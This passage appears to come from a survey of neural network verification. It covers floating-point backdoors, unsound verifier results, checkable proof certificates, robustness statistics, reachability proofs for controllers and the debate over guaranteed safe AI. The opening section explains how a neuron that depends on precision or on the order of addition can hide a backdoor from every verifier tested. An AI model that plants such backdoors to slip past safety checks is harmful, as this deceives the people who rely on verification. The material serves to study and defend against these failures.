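An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built backdoors by adding a neuron that computes a sum like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and using its output to switch the network's answers. One backdoored network classified 98.11% of MNIST images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, whose backdoor depended on the order of addition, classified 0.11% correctly on a GPU running PyTorch when images were processed one at a time and 98.11% when they were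 processed in batches of ten. All eight verifiers tested missed the backdoor that depended on precision. They also missed the hardest of the three that depended on order, though that one did not activate in any of the eight environments tried.

Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic can bound the deployed network's outputs if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the network, and that the bounds can fail if the order varies. The verifier seldom has this information. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks, omits these details, so the few studies that account for them verify the network's program code instead. According to *TAO* (2025), the order can also change with the way a GPU merges and schedules operations, and systems that force exact repeatability run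 more slowly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding the result removes the floating-point error entirely.

The verification competition VNN-COMP had a related problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that were valid only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the output shows a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that found it keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another verifier's proof.

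### Errors in verifiers

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query on a set of vision transformers, and the organisers later found that these results were unsound. Nobody noticed at first because no other program had found a counterexample.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen points by a small margin and to resist PGD everywhere else in the perturbation ball. They kept only the counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find, which left 206 in 26 small networks. Because each of these balls contains a counterexample, any reported proof of robustness for one of them must be wrong.

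α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both programs "proved" all nine balls robust when they split on neurons. They shared a library that wrongly assumed neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. Agreement between the two programs was therefore no evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 90% and 100% of the cases on two transformers, and the cause remains unknown. On the ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, no verifier gave a false proof.

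In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They list none for Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code. This is encouraging, but the organisers can reject a proof only if some program finds a valid counterexample.

SobolBox's results show how weak that check is. The program samples a network's outputs, searches for more extreme ones, and reports a proof if the range it has found contains no violation. Its own description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results.

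### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can avoid the need for trust by writing out its reasoning for a simpler program to check. In the two-neuron network with ε = 0.7, one case to exclude is a violation with both neurons active. It would require

4.25 − 6x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0.7

Multiplying the second inequality by 6 and adding it to the first gives 4.25 ≤ 4.2, which is false. The multipliers 1 and 6 are a complete certificate for this case, and a checker can confirm it with exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities like these has no solution. For branch-and-bound, the certificate must also list the cases so that the checker can confirm they cover every possibility.

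Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof-producing verifier depends on a particular base verifier, so it cannot check most other programs. Ladner and colleagues describe making proofs compulsory as a longer-term goal for the competition.

A checked proof may apply to a different network from the one in use. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers usually export a trained network to another format before verifying it, and that the export can lose part of the program or change how an operation treats the edges of an image.

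TorchLean defines networks inside Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It represents each network as a graph of exactly defined operations, and Lean can interpret the same graph with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. The shape of each array of numbers is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. Other verifiers can supply bounds, but TorchLean checks them against the graph before accepting them. George and colleagues also proved that, for supported graphs, their program for computing gradients returns the true derivative.

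The proofs do not cover the fast GPU routines, which TorchLean marks as unverified. An engineer who runs the network on a GPU must still trust that those routines match the definitions in Lean, including how they round.

### From tested images to new ones

A robustness proof for a test image covers only the ball around it, and a new photograph will practically never fall inside that ball. With ε = 8/255, one ball fills at most (16/255)^3072 of the space of CIFAR-10 images, a fraction with nearly 3,700 zeros after the decimal point. The proofs do support a statistical estimate, like a pollster's estimate from a sample.

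Ladner and colleagues describe a network for which α,β-CROWN proved 66.04% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images robust and correctly classified at ε = 2/255. If new images come independently from the same source, the verifier should succeed on 65.1% to 67.0% of them, with 95% confidence. The true share of robust images may be higher, because the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the test images.

For a wider version of the network, the verifier proved 60.28% of test inputs robust and left 14.33% undecided. The true share of robust test inputs is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the original network. Because these ranges overlap, it is still unknown which network is more robust, even after 20,000 queries of up to 1,000 seconds each.

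If the verifier proves the network robust on all n independent test cases, the failure rate on new inputs is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred proofs support a rate below 3%, and supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million. These figures also assume that the engineers did not use the test images to choose the network and that future images resemble the test images, which may not hold if the camera changes.

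A system can instead verify each input as it arrives, which is practical with certificates that take little compute, such as those from Lipschitz-limited networks. The correct label is unknown at that point, so the proof shows only that the answer is stable. This still helps against an attacker. If the network gives the same answer everywhere within ε of the received input, and the attacker moved the original by at most ε, the network would have given the original that answer too.

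Verifying a property over an entire input domain does not depend on a sample of inputs. The competition benchmark Cersyve, for instance, requires safety conditions to hold at every state in a bounded region, but its control tasks have only two to six state variables.

### Changes that a ball does not describe

Moving a picture sideways has only one degree of freedom, but a shift of one pixel can turn black pixels white along every edge. A maximum-norm ball that contains such a change has ε = 1, so it contains every possible image.

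Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 1 and 0, and a white bar moves from the first towards the second by a fraction s of a pixel. The values become 1 − s and s, which always add up to 1. A box that limits each pixel separately also allows both to be 0, as if the bar had vanished, so a verifier that works from the box cannot prove that the sum stays above 0.5. The proof is immediate if s is the input instead and an extra linear layer computes the two pixels from it.

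The MetaRoom benchmark for indoor robots uses the pixel-box approach for camera movement. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of object while the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering a one-degree turn would take 2,000 separate proofs of that size.

Another benchmark uses the extra-layer approach for shear, which slants a handwritten digit. A generator network turns the original digit and a short code into a slanted digit, and the verifier treats the generator and classifier as one network. The proof covers all codes within a fixed distance of a central code. Engineers could train a generator on fog or snow in the same way, but the proof would then cover the generator's images, which might differ from real fog or snow.

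The competition represents rewordings of a sentence with a box around the embeddings of the sentence and its variants, some written by a language model. The proofs cover a classifier with 128 hidden neurons, but not the language model that produces the embeddings. A rewording that is not among the variants used to build the box may also lie outside it, and the proof would not cover that rewording.

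### A correct network inside a larger system

A controller can satisfy its specification at every input and still make a system fail. Suppose a controller must bring a vehicle to position 0. A proof shows that at any position x it commands the velocity −3x, which always points towards 0. If the controller updates once per second, a vehicle at 1 moves to −2, then 4, then −8. If it updates ten times per second, each step multiplies the position by 0.7 and the vehicle settles at 0.

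Proofs about a system controlled by a neural network have to include the system's equations of motion. A program starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for that set, and works out where the system could be at the next update. It repeats this for every update, so small overestimates can accumulate until the set is too large for the program to prove anything.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four programs on 12 tasks of this kind. The table shows some of the results, with running times in seconds. A dash means no result was listed.

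| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | violated |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | undecided | – |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | undecided | – |
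| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |

The pendulum results conflict because the programs modelled different systems. Three modelled a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds, as the task specifies. immrax modelled one that updates continuously, and in that model the pendulum reaches the safe range too late.

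A safety proof can also depend on assumptions about how people behave. In a collision-avoidance task, networks advise a pilot once per second to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within given limits. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Both found a violation when the same networks were paired with a pilot who makes the least favourable choice.

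Robust training made the obstacle task much easier to prove, especially for CORA, but the networks are still tiny, with at most 1,000 neurons. Docking remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends non-linearly on position. JuliaReach could prove that docking met the rule only after the range of initial speeds was halved.

### Properties without a formula

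Even a proof about the whole system relies on a specification, which can be too weak or too strict. One object-detection benchmark requires that at least one predicted box still identifies the object after any allowed change to the image. A detector that also reported nonexistent pedestrians would satisfy this rule, though it might make a car brake for no reason. The collision-avoidance property φ2 was too strict, since most of its counterexamples turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

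With these properties, engineers can at least compare a proposed formula with what they want. "Give medical advice that does no harm" is much harder to formalise, because it depends on the patient, what the patient does with the advice, and which risks count as acceptable. The text benchmark instead sets a simpler goal, requiring a classifier to recognise certain questions however people word them. That could help a chatbot notice a risky question, but it doesn't limit what the chatbot says in reply.

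### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from networks to the behaviour of powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests cannot provide strong enough assurance for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. They propose using a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

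Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give certainty about symbols, and apply to the physical world only as far as a model of that world is accurate. He doubts that anyone can build adequate models for the most serious threats, or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For example, to guarantee that a machine never makes a dangerous piece of DNA, engineers would need a model that predicts what any DNA sequence does in the human body.

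The 2024 proposal partly allows for this, because its world model can include uncertainty and its guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. That limit still depends on the model, as the pendulum results show on a very small scale. Progress on such models has also been slow. Sasaki and colleagues report that the lists of proved, violated and undecided tasks were essentially the same in 2026 as in 2025, and that the main gains were in speed.

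The objection about scale has weakened somewhat, because AI systems can now write both difficult proofs and competitive verifiers such as Vibecheck. But proofs about large networks still need a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds.

Proofs about language models are at a much earlier stage. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Understanding each network's inner workings made the proofs shorter, but small unexplained errors added up and weakened the bounds. TorchLean now has an exact definition of attention, the central operation in language models. With it, researchers can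 state theorems about a language model, but the definition does not establish which theorem would mean that the model is safe.

Engineers can also check an AI system's output instead of verifying the system itself. Nobody had to verify the OpenAI system that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because Lean checked its proof. This also works for a computer program that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, or for a control command that a small verified program can reject. It does not work for medical advice until someone can formally define good advice.
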